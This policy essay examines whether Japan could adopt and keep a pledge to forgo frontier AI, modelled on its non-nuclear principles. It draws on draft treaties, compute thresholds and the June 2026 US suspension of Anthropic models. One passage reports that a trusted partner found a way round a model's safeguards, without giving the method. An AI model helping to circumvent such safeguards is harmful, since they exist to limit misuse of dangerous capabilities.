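By August 2026, 91,105 officially recognised survivors were still alive, about a quarter of the original number, Newsday reported. Their average age was over 86, and the youngest were too small in 1945 to remember the attack clearly. At the Hiroshima ceremony, two schoolchildren called themselves the last generation to hear about the bombing directly from survivors. Museums, recordings and trained storytellers can preserve what the survivors said, but they cannot replace survivors who question a prime minister in person about her plans.

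Komeito's departure had a quicker effect. The party left the coalition in October 2025, mainly over the LDP's handling of political funding scandals, not over nuclear weapons. While Komeito was in government, a prime minister who wanted to change the third principle had to persuade a party that was religiously committed to nuclear abolition and whose members campaigned for LDP candidates in close districts. Komeito had tolerated the Okada answer, but it would have found signing a public document that stated the exception far harder. Takaichi now has to satisfy the JIP, which asked for a review. Its leader, Hirofumi Yoshimura, said in August that there was "room for debate" about the third principle.

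According to Takenaka, the LDP won 316 of the 465 lower house seats in the election of 8 February 2026, and the JIP won another 36. Komeito and the Constitutional Democrats had formed the Centrist Reform Alliance to contest the election, and their defeat accounts for most of the fall in the number of members reluctant to change security policy. Opposition within the LDP is weaker too. Most of the party's factions dissolved in 2024 after scandals, and Takenaka thinks this has given the prime minister more freedom to overrule her colleagues. Kishida can still object in public, but he no longer leads a faction that could threaten to withdraw its support.

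Takaichi had campaigned largely on the economy and avoided saying what she would do about the principles, so the landslide was not a vote to change them. In the University of Tokyo survey, which began the day after the election, more than half of respondents opposed American nuclear weapons in Japan or were reluctant to accept them. Many people evidently voted for parties whose leaders are more willing than they are to let the weapons in. When few voters choose a party for its nuclear policy, a confident government can risk changing that policy.

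The cabinet lifted the ban on lethal arms exports in April. In the June–July poll, Xinhua reports, 36 per cent wanted to limit exports to non-lethal equipment and 53 per cent wanted the ban kept or the policy reconsidered. The government did not reverse its decision. The public is much more attached to the three non-nuclear principles, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki hold annual ceremonies for the victims of the atomic bombs, but this case shows that large majorities in polls are not enough to stop this cabinet. The next scheduled national election is for the upper house in 2028.

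### What has renewed the resistance

Nihon Hidankyo, the atomic bomb survivors' group, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024 for its campaign to abolish nuclear weapons and its use of testimony. The prize gave the survivors a new international audience and made it more embarrassing for a Japanese prime minister to ignore them. In his 2025 speech in Hiroshima, Ishiba called the award exceptionally significant. But his government had declined to observe a meeting of the nuclear ban treaty's members that March, less than three months after the survivors collected the prize in Oslo.

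Takaichi's plans have probably done more than the prize to mobilise people. Some candidates in the July 2025 upper house election spoke openly about nuclear sharing or a Japanese bomb, as a reporter reminded Ishiba in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by the Prime Minister regarding His Attendance* (2025). When newspapers reported that November that the LDP was discussing a review of the principles, survivors' groups protested, and Nagasaki's mayor, Shiro Suzuki, asked the government to uphold them. The groups protested again in December after the unnamed official called for a Japanese bomb. On 10 July 2026 a crowd gathered outside the Diet to oppose a range of Takaichi's policies, according to a Xinhua caption in Li's article. It is hard to tell how many came because of the nuclear principles, and Chinese state media have an interest in making such protests look large.

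Some evidence suggests that the attachment will outlast the survivors. The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, surveyed people aged 17 to 19 online in March 2026 for its *Awareness Survey of 18-Year-Olds* (2026). Only 48 per cent described Japan's international situation as peaceful, 16 points fewer than three years earlier. When the foundation asked why Japan was at peace, the most common answer was still the existence of the three principles. Historians might give more credit to the American alliance, but teenagers who think the principles keep Japan safe have a reason to defend them that does not depend on having met a survivor. A government could undermine that reason by persuading them that the principles have become dangerous.

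Together these pressures seem to have affected the form of the government's plan more than its direction. Takaichi's office reportedly left it to the JIP to call for a review, and by November the government was discussing an exception rather than a deletion. American caution or a lack of military need may also have contributed, but neither would explain why politicians were so reluctant to be the first to ask. The timetable also helps the cabinet, because if it decides on 18 December, Takaichi will have more than seven months before she must face the survivors in Hiroshima.

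## What a Japanese pledge to forgo frontier AI would consist of

No Japanese government has proposed a pledge to forgo frontier AI, and no foreign government appears to have asked Japan for one. Governments instead ask each other to cooperate on safety. On 9 November 2026 Takaichi joined a French-hosted meeting online and named cyberattacks and loss of control among the new security challenges that advanced AI poses, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She also said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon.

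The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that evening, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which presupposes that companies will keep building them. Japan may have declined even this commitment. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Takaichi did not sign the closing document, but it comes from a small German news site and needs confirmation.

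### Why some researchers want most states to abstain

The idea that most countries should stay out of frontier training comes from researchers, and its most detailed version is a draft treaty by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt must cover every country because the danger does not depend on who builds the system. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. That developer could be in a rich country with a large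 chip industry, such as Japan.

The draft's limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform in training a model. Parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Developers would need approval for runs above 10²². To make secret training impractically slow, the draft also forbids keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place outside monitored facilities. At their full rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach 10²⁴. At half that speed, which is more realistic, they would need four years.

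Inspectors would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption and intelligence, and would track new ones from the factory. They would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, because the draft restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. A limit on computation alone would therefore permit increasingly capable models.

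The draft differs from the NPT in two ways that matter to Japan. It would require the United States and China to stop too, whereas the NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. It would also put those two countries in charge of the system. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. To train a medium-sized model, a Japanese university would have to give inspectors access to its code and data and then get a Chinese official's consent. It is hard to imagine Takaichi's government agreeing to this.

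In return, parties could keep using existing AI, and might receive security benefits and access to computing facilities for permitted purposes. The treaty's technical body could exempt work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the limits. States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Japan can already buy both, so the main benefit of joining would be keeping that access.

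Other proposals would require less of Japan. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival powers to deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They want to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors but encourage states to use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. Their strategy does not require a Japanese pledge, although the threat of sabotage gives a country with few defences against it some reason not to try for the lead.

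*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an American-led project of allied governments and companies that could eventually absorb national model developers. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the project first, or even exclusively. Training frontier models outside the project would remain legal, but almost nobody could do it. Japan would give up having its own frontier model in return for a share in an allied one, which is more than it gets from the nuclear umbrella.

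Compensation could also include access to models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States slows its AI development under Chinese monitoring. In that scenario, China might receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. Japan would gain little from older models as long as it can buy the current ones.

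Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement signed by China and the members of NATO. Japan is not among them, though Finke thinks all states able to host frontier development would probably sign. He also notes that most proposals include an end to the restrictions, because a permanent limit would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A pledge by Japan alone would provide neither the verification nor the common rules they asked for.

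### Defining the pledge

The three non-nuclear principles suggest a form for the pledge, with one AI counterpart for each.

| Nuclear principle | AI counterpart | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Not possessing | Not possessing frontier model weights | Japanese public bodies or companies holding a copy of such a model |
| Not producing | Not training frontier models | Training by anyone under Japanese jurisdiction, in Japan or abroad |
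| Not permitting introduction | Not hosting other states' frontier systems | Foreign developers training or running such models in Japanese data centres |

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer's permission, so holding the weights is the nearest equivalent to possessing a nuclear weapon. The comparison is loose, because weights, unlike warheads, can be copied in hours.

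"Frontier" is the harder word to define because, unlike "warhead", what it covers changes within a few years. A model that led the world in 2024 is unremarkable now. A fixed limit on computation would be easy to state. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) calls such limits an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous, and observes that treaty drafters generally prefer lower limits than legislators do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty.

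In December 2024 the National Institute of Informatics, a public research body in Tokyo, released a model with about 172 billion weights, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft treaty's ceiling would have prohibited this model, but a pledge to forgo *frontier* AI should permit it, because it was nowhere near the best in the world. The most workable definition would probably cover models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that match the leading models of the day. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models for the government, could compare models above that threshold with the leading ones.

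### The trouble with the third principle

The nuclear umbrella protects Japan only as long as nobody uses the weapons, and Japanese people never have to handle them, whereas a foreign AI model is useful to Japan only if people there use it, preferably every day. American companies already run leading models from data centres in Tokyo and Osaka for Japanese customers who want quick answers and want their data to stay in the country. If Japan interpreted "hosting" as broadly as it interprets the "introduction" of nuclear weapons, which includes even port calls by ships carrying them, these data centres would immediately put it in breach of its pledge.

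The government's own plans also conflict with a strict reading of the pledge. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) commits the cabinet to using "highly capable frontier AI" to search important government systems for security flaws. Officials could use a model in the United States, but that would send details of those flaws abroad.

The third principle would therefore have to be narrower than its nuclear counterpart. Japan could forbid foreign companies to train frontier models on its territory but let them run finished ones, as long as the developer kept control of the weights. This condition resembles the American custody rule in nuclear sharing. Such a pledge would limit what Japan builds and what foreign companies build there, but would leave the country as dependent on foreign AI as before.

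### Four hard cases

**Fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model.** Some developers publish their models' weights, and Japanese universities and companies have often trained these models further on Japanese text. Most of these projects are small. Training a 70-billion-weight model on another 100 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² operations, less than half the draft treaty's limit for further training. Training it on about 240 billion tokens would exceed the limit.

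The pledge should count the operations used in a model's original training as well as those used to adjust it, because most of the model's ability comes from the original training. If somebody published a true frontier model, a Japanese company could download it, adjust it slightly and own one of the best systems in the world without having trained it. The pledge should treat this as possession, however little computation the adjustment took. It would still allow holding or tuning open models that trail the leaders. The rule would be nearly impossible to enforce against private downloads, so in practice it would bind ministries, universities and large companies.

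**Renting computing power abroad.** A Japanese company could train a frontier model in a Malaysian or American data centre without using any chips in Japan, so a pledge limited to Japanese territory would not prevent this. Scher and colleagues would require each state to stop any "entity within its jurisdiction". That wording plainly covers a Tokyo company that rents chips overseas, but it is less clear whether it covers the company's foreign subsidiaries. Japan could extend the ban to subsidiaries by statute, but it would still need the foreign cloud company, or that company's government, to disclose what the customer was doing. International inspectors can check Japan's nuclear material largely by visiting Japan, but a visit to Japan would not find a training run abroad.

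**A foreign company's data centre in Japan.** On the narrower reading, an American company could run its models for Japanese customers at a site in Osaka but could not train its next frontier model there. The same chips can do both jobs. The company might refuse, for commercial reasons, to disclose how it was using them, and the government would then have to infer compliance from silence, as it does with visiting American ships. But the government has more power over a data centre than over a warship. It could require inspections as a condition of electricity supply or planning permission, though the company might then build elsewhere.

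The pledge would allow the defence ministry to train a model to find missile launchers in satellite pictures, using far fewer operations than the threshold of 10²⁵. The pledge concerns the most capable general-purpose models, and a specialised model can be useful in war without being nearly that capable or general. Voters might reasonably feel misled if a government had presented the pledge as a peace policy in the tradition of the 1967 non-nuclear principles.

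Better algorithms make this case harder to handle over time. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations in 2031 could do what one trained with about 2.4 × 10²⁶ does today. The military could eventually have a model about as capable as today's frontier models without crossing the first filter. The draft treaty addresses this by restricting research everywhere, which Japan could not do alone. A Japanese pledge would need a limit that officials review every year or two, and each review would invite argument over whether to tighten or loosen it.

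### What Japan's policy is now

Japan's current policy favors developing AI over abstaining from it. In May 2025 the Diet passed a law to encourage AI research and use, usually called the AI Promotion Act. The Act requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI, but it does not limit the size of models, create a licensing system or penalize developers. It relies mainly on guidance and voluntary cooperation. The cabinet has promised to keep the Act under review as frontier AI becomes more dangerous, so stricter rules are possible.

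The cabinet adopted its first basic plan on AI in December 2025. In it, the cabinet conceded that Japan was behind other advanced countries in AI development, even some with smaller economies, and that the gap was growing each year, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). Its second plan, of July 2026, aims for open "AI Sovereignty", meaning that Japan should be able to choose and run its own AI systems without depending too heavily on any one country or company. The cabinet also wants other countries to depend on Japan for chips, materials and equipment.

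The second plan focuses mostly on AI for particular industries and on "physical AI", which controls robots and vehicles. Japan's Cabinet Office cites projections that public and private investment in these fields and in semiconductors will reach roughly 100 trillion yen by fiscal 2040. Japan also supports general-purpose models. *Japan’s $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a five-year programme, starting in fiscal 2026, to build the country's largest such model, partly for national security. About 180,000 government employees have access to an AI service called GENAI. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* announces tests of models from five Japanese developers on the service, with a Japanese company's cloud among the platforms.

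The defence ministry also intends to use more AI under a new policy, the Defence AI Vision, published on 27 November 2026. According to *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), a Kyodo report carried by The Straits Times, the ministry wants AI to analyse radar and satellite data, help with cyber defence and speed up decisions. Its earlier policy required "human involvement", and the new one states that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The ministry also wants to choose its own systems and avoid relying on a single supplier. These rules cover how the armed forces use AI and do not limit how capable it may be.

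The revised security documents will probably go further. On 25 November the government showed LDP members an outline of the sections on economic security, and they broadly approved it. Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reports that the documents will declare Japan's aim to become a leading AI nation behind the United States and China, and will call for less reliance on foreign AI. The cabinet may therefore publish an exception to the non-nuclear principles in the same set of documents as an aim that conflicts with a pledge to forgo frontier AI. Third place would not necessarily require a frontier model, but a government with this aim is unlikely to promise never to build one.

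### What Japan would give up

Japan would give up very little present capability. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term "AI middle-power" for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy their models, and Japan fits that description. The Daiwa Institute of Research's *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) doubts that Japan yet has what it needs to keep developing and running competitive models. When Sato renounced nuclear weapons, Japan had a much more realistic prospect of building one than it now has of building frontier AI.

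How much Japan would give up depends heavily on the definition. With a first filter of 10²⁵ operations and the narrower rule on hosting, Japan could keep its robots, its industrial AI, its chip industry and most of its domestic language models, but it might have to scale back its programme for a very large national model. With the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, Japan would have to abandon even models like the one from the National Institute of Informatics, and "AI Sovereignty" would mean little beyond choosing among foreign suppliers.

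Under either definition, Japan would lose the option of building its own frontier model if foreign ones became unavailable. Fortune reported that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two of its most advanced models entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls. A Japanese bank could have managed with an older model, but officials looking for flaws in government networks would have been worse off, since an attacker with a better model might find the flaws first.

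Sato had Johnson's promise of protection before he announced the principles. Japan has no comparable promise about AI, because the security treaty does not oblige the United States to keep American models available to Japanese users. A prime minister who wanted to make the pledge would do well to first obtain a promise of access to the current generation of models, including in a crisis. None of these proposals includes such a promise for a state that forgoes frontier AI.

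## Would the AI pledge last under similar threat?

Japan's nuclear record can support either answer. It suggests that a pledge to forgo frontier AI could erode, because Japanese politicians under pressure from China, North Korea and Russia have loosened nuclear policy where the law was weakest. An AI pledge would also cost Japan money and would lack the support that memory of the atomic bombings gives the nuclear principles. But no cabinet since 2022 has proposed to possess, produce or share nuclear weapons. A treaty, a statute and American protection all favoured that restraint, and a government could try to give an AI pledge the same supports.

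### Why it might erode

The pessimist slightly overstates what has happened. The written policy on 6 December 2026 was the same as in 2022. The Okada answer, which may supply the exception, dates from 2010, when no new threat prompted it. Since 2022 governments have gone from repeating that answer to considering whether to publish it, a modest change for almost five years of growing danger.

Non-introduction has the weakest legal protection of the three principles, but that may not be why it came under pressure. It is also the one that can inconvenience the American navy, and probably the one voters care about least. Arms exports help to separate these explanations, because the limits on them had the same legal form as non-introduction and cabinets removed nearly all of them. Manufacturers wanted the sales, and few voters minded enough to stop them. Weak law seems to permit loosening, while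 the balance between supporters and opponents of a change determines how far it goes. This is worse for the AI pledge than the pessimist's argument from weak law alone, because many companies would want the pledge relaxed and no organised group in Japan exists to defend it.

The premise about memory is sound, because the atomic bombings influenced policy through survivors' groups, annual ceremonies and a coalition party with religious convictions against nuclear weapons, and AI has no counterpart to any of these. An AI disaster might create one, but it could also weaken support for the pledge. When an American model with alarming hacking abilities appeared in spring 2026, the Japanese government responded by asking for access to it.

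Companies would probably press to loosen the pledge's clause on hosting foreign systems before they challenged its ban on training. Japan has no frontier developer, so the pledge would not close an existing business, and companies usually fight harder to keep revenue than to win a right they have never used. The firms with the most at stake are those that run or resell American models in Japan. SoftBank, for instance, has invested in OpenAI and is working with it on defensive AI for the Japanese market. Such firms would want a loose hosting rule and might have little interest in a Japanese rival.

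### Why it might hold

The optimist is right about cabinets but not about politicians in general. An official in Takaichi's office wanted Japan to have nuclear weapons, and 37 per cent of lower house members wanted to explore nuclear sharing.

The cabinets' reasons for holding firm are harder to establish. Kishida cited the Atomic Energy Basic Act when he refused nuclear sharing, and even the official who wanted a bomb acknowledged the NPT. But there were many other reasons to refuse. Bombs at known airfields would have invited attack, and a national arsenal would have endangered both the alliance and the supply of uranium. Since these reasons all favoured the same decision as the law, Japan's record alone cannot show how much the law contributed. The optimistic case for an AI pledge depends on the law having contributed a good deal, because law is the easiest of these restraints to copy.

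A statute would be the quickest to obtain, although Takaichi's coalition has no upper house majority and a later Diet could repeal it. A treaty would be stronger only if it reproduced what deters Japan from leaving the NPT, above all the threat to its uranium imports. The nearest equivalent for AI is the supply of advanced chips, which Japan mostly buys abroad. A treaty that made chip sales depend on compliance would deter Japan from abandoning the pledge, but no such treaty exists, and Japan could not create one alone.

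### The two pledges side by side

The table's nuclear column is based on the historical record. Nobody has made the AI pledge, so most of the next column is inference, and the last column gives the basis for that inference.

| Feature | Three non-nuclear principles | Pledge to forgo frontier AI | Basis for the AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding experience | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the Bikini test | Nothing comparable in Japan | Evidence, though an accident could change it |
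| Legal form | Treaty and statute for possession and production; resolutions and policy for non-introduction | Cabinet policy or a statute at first; no treaty to join | Evidence that no treaty is in force; the rest is inference |
| Substitute supplied by an ally | The nuclear umbrella, under a security treaty | Access to American models, with no treaty behind it | Evidence from June 2026 |
| Verification | International inspection of nuclear material; none of visiting American ships | Feasible at large Japanese data centres; poor for training abroad and private downloads | Inference |
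| Cost of keeping | Little lost trade; dependence on Washington | Rises as frontier models become more useful; depends on the definition | Inference |
| Speed of reversal | Three months' notice, an amending law, then years to build a secure force | A day to drop a cabinet policy; weeks to cross the training limit; years to catch the leaders | Inference, partly from arithmetic |
| Ease of reinterpretation | High for "introduction", low for possession and production | High for all three clauses, because the frontier moves | Inference from the history of "introduction" |

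Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at half speed would reach the pledge's suggested first filter of 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days. A model that needed a hundred times as many operations would take the same chips more than six years. Japan could therefore break its pledge within a month and still have nothing to match the leading American models, so a sensible cabinet would have little reason to rush. Advocates of a national model could use the same figures to argue for starting long before any crisis.

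### What happened to American access in June 2026

For the AI pledge to last as the nuclear one has, access to American models would have to give Japan most of the benefit of building its own, as the US nuclear umbrella does for nuclear weapons. Japan's early access to the most sensitive of these models depended on a deal between finance ministers. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, for defensive work. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, agreed with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Japanese users should be among them. Bessent said this would take two weeks, and it took a little over three, according to *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), a transcript from Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA). *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150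 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*, by Jiji Press, reports that the Japanese government and several financial institutions received access on 2 June. A few days earlier, OpenAI had arranged to give certain Japanese institutions its GPT-5.5-Cyber model "in coordination with the U.S. government", according to the FSA's transcript of 29 May.

On 9 June Anthropic announced two successors built on one underlying model. It offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations and put Fable 5 on general sale, with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to disable both for all customers to be sure of complying, and that its other models would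 stay available. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence before exporting a named product and can be sent without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis is plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, since the US House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access within the law. The dispute did not concern Japan. The US government said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only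 minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

Ordinary Japanese users lost Fable 5 after three days, but the effect on the banks is less clear. 新田 and 田邉 (2026) wrote in *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか*, a report for the Daiwa Institute of Research, that large banks had been securing and testing Mythos Preview and now had to rethink procedures they were still introducing. If the order covered only the two new models, as Anthropic's statement implies, the banks may have kept the older one. Katayama said on 16 June that a pause in testing was "not necessarily a major issue". She worried more that three days of public release had already increased the danger of attacks. According to the FSA's transcript of that press conference, she also said that Washington had not yet given Japan a precise official explanation, and that Japan would be content with "most-favored" treatment on information.

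When Washington relaxed the order, it put American users first. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 stayed off, according to PC Watch's *Claude Mythos 5が米一部企業で利用可能に。Fable 5の一般再開はまだ* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that American officials had worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, so belonging to an allied country was evidently not enough to secure access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic was then still arranging with the government to give Mythos 5 to partners outside the United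 States. The date usually given for the end of the restrictions, 1 July, is therefore right for the general public but too early for a Japanese bank waiting for Mythos 5, the stronger model.

The interruption did Japan little lasting harm because older models still worked, OpenAI's arrangement offered another route, and it lasted less than three weeks. But it showed how weakly Japan's access to American AI is guaranteed. An official cut off Fable 5 by sending one letter to one company, whereas a president would have to disregard a treaty in the middle of a war to abandon Japan under the nuclear umbrella. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Relying on American AI is safer than relying on the umbrella in one respect, because a Japanese user notices at once when a model stops working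 and can usually switch to another. Japan might discover that the umbrella had failed only after an attack.

Later events made a repetition more likely. In mid-June 新田 and 田邉 judged a one-off measure against Anthropic the most likely outcome, ahead of wider controls on powerful models. By the end of the month OpenAI was restricting its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the US government's request. The Center for American Progress, a Washington research group usually close to the Democrats, describes the resulting arrangements as licensing in all but name. The administration has not published its framework for overseeing new models. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that it was unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A Japanese cabinet that made the pledge now could not know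 how much access to American models it could rely on.

### Five states leave the landmine treaty

Recent withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, suggest that putting a pledge in a treaty gives it only limited protection. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in choosing weapons. Finland announced on 1 April that it also intended to leave. Its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said that the country faced no immediate military threat but had to prepare for a more dangerous Russia. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026, all within a year of the joint recommendation.

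These law-abiding democracies withdrew from the treaty legally and with large parliamentary majorities, 157 to 18 in Finland's case. Russia had never joined, so the treaty bound them but not their likely enemy. Japan would be in the same position if it gave up frontier AI while China kept developing it.

Two features of the treaty probably made the exits more likely. It allows no reservations, so a government that wanted mines for one stretch of border had to leave altogether. And although a withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, a state at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. The drafters meant this rule to keep the ban in force when it mattered most, but in 2025 it encouraged careful governments to leave while they were still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, could not leave in time to benefit, and in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending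 the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. Estonia's defence minister said that his country had no current plans to stockpile or use mines, which suggests that it mainly wanted the option to do so.

Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban treaty. Its diplomats had hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty, and its foreign minister argued that weakening the ban would make it easier for fighters elsewhere to use mines. All five states that left the treaty remained in the NPT. The threat from Russia was the same in both cases, but NATO gave them nuclear protection without weapons of their own, and building a bomb would have cost far more than stocking mines.

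| Restraint | Legal form | Public attachment | Result under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: no nuclear weapons of its own | Treaty and statute | Strong | Held |
| Japan: non-introduction | Resolutions and policy | Strong, with some doubt | An exception under consideration |
| Japan: arms export limits | Resolution and policy | Moderate | Nearly all removed in steps |
| Five European states: no anti-personnel mines | Treaty | Weak compared with fear of Russia | Abandoned within a year |

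The four cases fit the view that a treaty protects a promise poorly when voters do not care much about the promise and no ally supplies a substitute. But four cases cannot prove a rule, and the column on public attachment is partly a judgement. An AI pledge would begin close to the landmine case, with one advantage. Armies know how to lay mines and can buy them quickly, whereas a Japanese government that dropped its AI pledge would wait years for the benefit.

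### A Chinese military lead in AI

If China fielded military AI clearly better than anything Japan could use, Japan would probably give up the clause against possessing frontier model weights first. A Japanese model would take too long to train, so Japan would turn to American ones. Even a narrow pledge would let the Self-Defense Forces use a model that its developer ran in a Japanese data centre. But commanders would not want to rely in combat on a system that a company or the US Commerce Department could turn off, so they would ask for their own copy of the weights.

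A cabinet would probably reinterpret the clause before repealing it. It could put the model on a sealed server at a Japanese base, leave the encryption keys with the American developer, and say that Japan did not possess the weights. NATO makes a similar claim about the American nuclear bombs that allied pilots train to drop.

A narrow exception, written in advance, could limit the damage to the pledge. It might allow one sealed copy of a frontier model for defensive use in a "survival-threatening situation" under the 2015 security laws, with the Diet's approval and a fixed end date. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that a government with no partial way out may leave altogether.

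The objection is that such an exception would hardly be temporary. Technicians would have to install the server and officers would have to practise with it long before a war, as with storage vaults for nuclear bombs. Copies of the model could also stay behind, and proving that they were all gone would be harder than seeing a visiting submarine leave Yokosuka. Officers and officials would find daily uses for a frontier model, unlike a nuclear port call, so Yamakawa's warning about exceptions applies more strongly here than to the ships he had in mind.

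The trigger would also be open to dispute, because analysts cannot judge how capable a rival's software is from satellite pictures, as they can count missile silos. A cabinet could declare that China was ahead on the basis of secret evidence that the Diet could not check.

### Loss of American access

A short interruption would probably not break any clause. In June 2026 Japanese firms looked for ways around the interruption. On 22 June the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched Fugu, a system that divides a task among several existing models and combines their answers. Sakana says its best version matches Fable 5, but *Sovereign AI After Fugu*, a commentary from the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo, says this needs independent validation. Sakana built Fugu without training a frontier model (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*), so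 the pledge would permit it and Japan could use it as a hedge.

Ito (2026), in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, argues from this that a country gains more from being able to choose among many models than from owning one. Ito co-founded Sakana, so he is also promoting his own product. The argument is strongest when only one supplier disappears. If Washington restricted all the leading US developers, Fugu would have only Japanese and open models to use, and the Institute of Geoeconomics accepts that combining models does not end dependence on the wider AI industry. Relying on open Chinese models would be awkward for a government whose main security worry is China.

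If Japan went several months without access, it would drop the ban on training first, because there would be no American model to host or possess. The June order gave advocates of a national model their best example. Within five days, 新田 and 田邉 suggested that Japan look again at developing and securing frontier models itself. They do not speak for the government, but its plans already pointed in that direction. Breaking the pledge after a cut-off would help little, however, because Japan would need years to build a model and large numbers of advanced chips, whose export the United States also controls. Anyone who expected a long cut-off would want to start training beforehand, so doubts about access could undermine the pledge even while Japan could still use every model.

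An access guarantee is the obvious remedy. An agreement like the 1960 exchange of notes could require the United States to consult Japan before restricting models used by listed Japanese ministries, banks and power companies. It could also require that those bodies be treated the same as American ones when access returned. Under such an agreement, they would have regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June with the first American organisations, or at least been told why not.

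Such a promise would be least reliable in the emergency for which Japan wanted it. An American president who believed that a model endangered national security would not wait for talks with Tokyo, and Anthropic could not lawfully have kept a private promise to Japanese customers after the order arrived. Congress could write an exception for Japan into export law, which would bind the department more firmly, but it could also amend that law later.

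Japan could instead make the pledge conditional, so that the ban on training would lapse if access stopped for, say, six months. This would at least make clear what the promise depends on, and it would give an American government that valued Japanese restraint a reason to keep supplying models. But it would also let Washington end a Japanese policy by neglect, and Japanese supporters of a national model might even welcome a long dispute because it would lift the ban.

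### Another party's breach

This shock can happen only under a treaty, since a country that makes a promise alone has no partner who can break it. The nuclear record is encouraging. Japan stayed in the NPT after North Korea announced its withdrawal and tested a bomb, because the US nuclear umbrella covered the new danger and the drawbacks of building a Japanese bomb were still too great.

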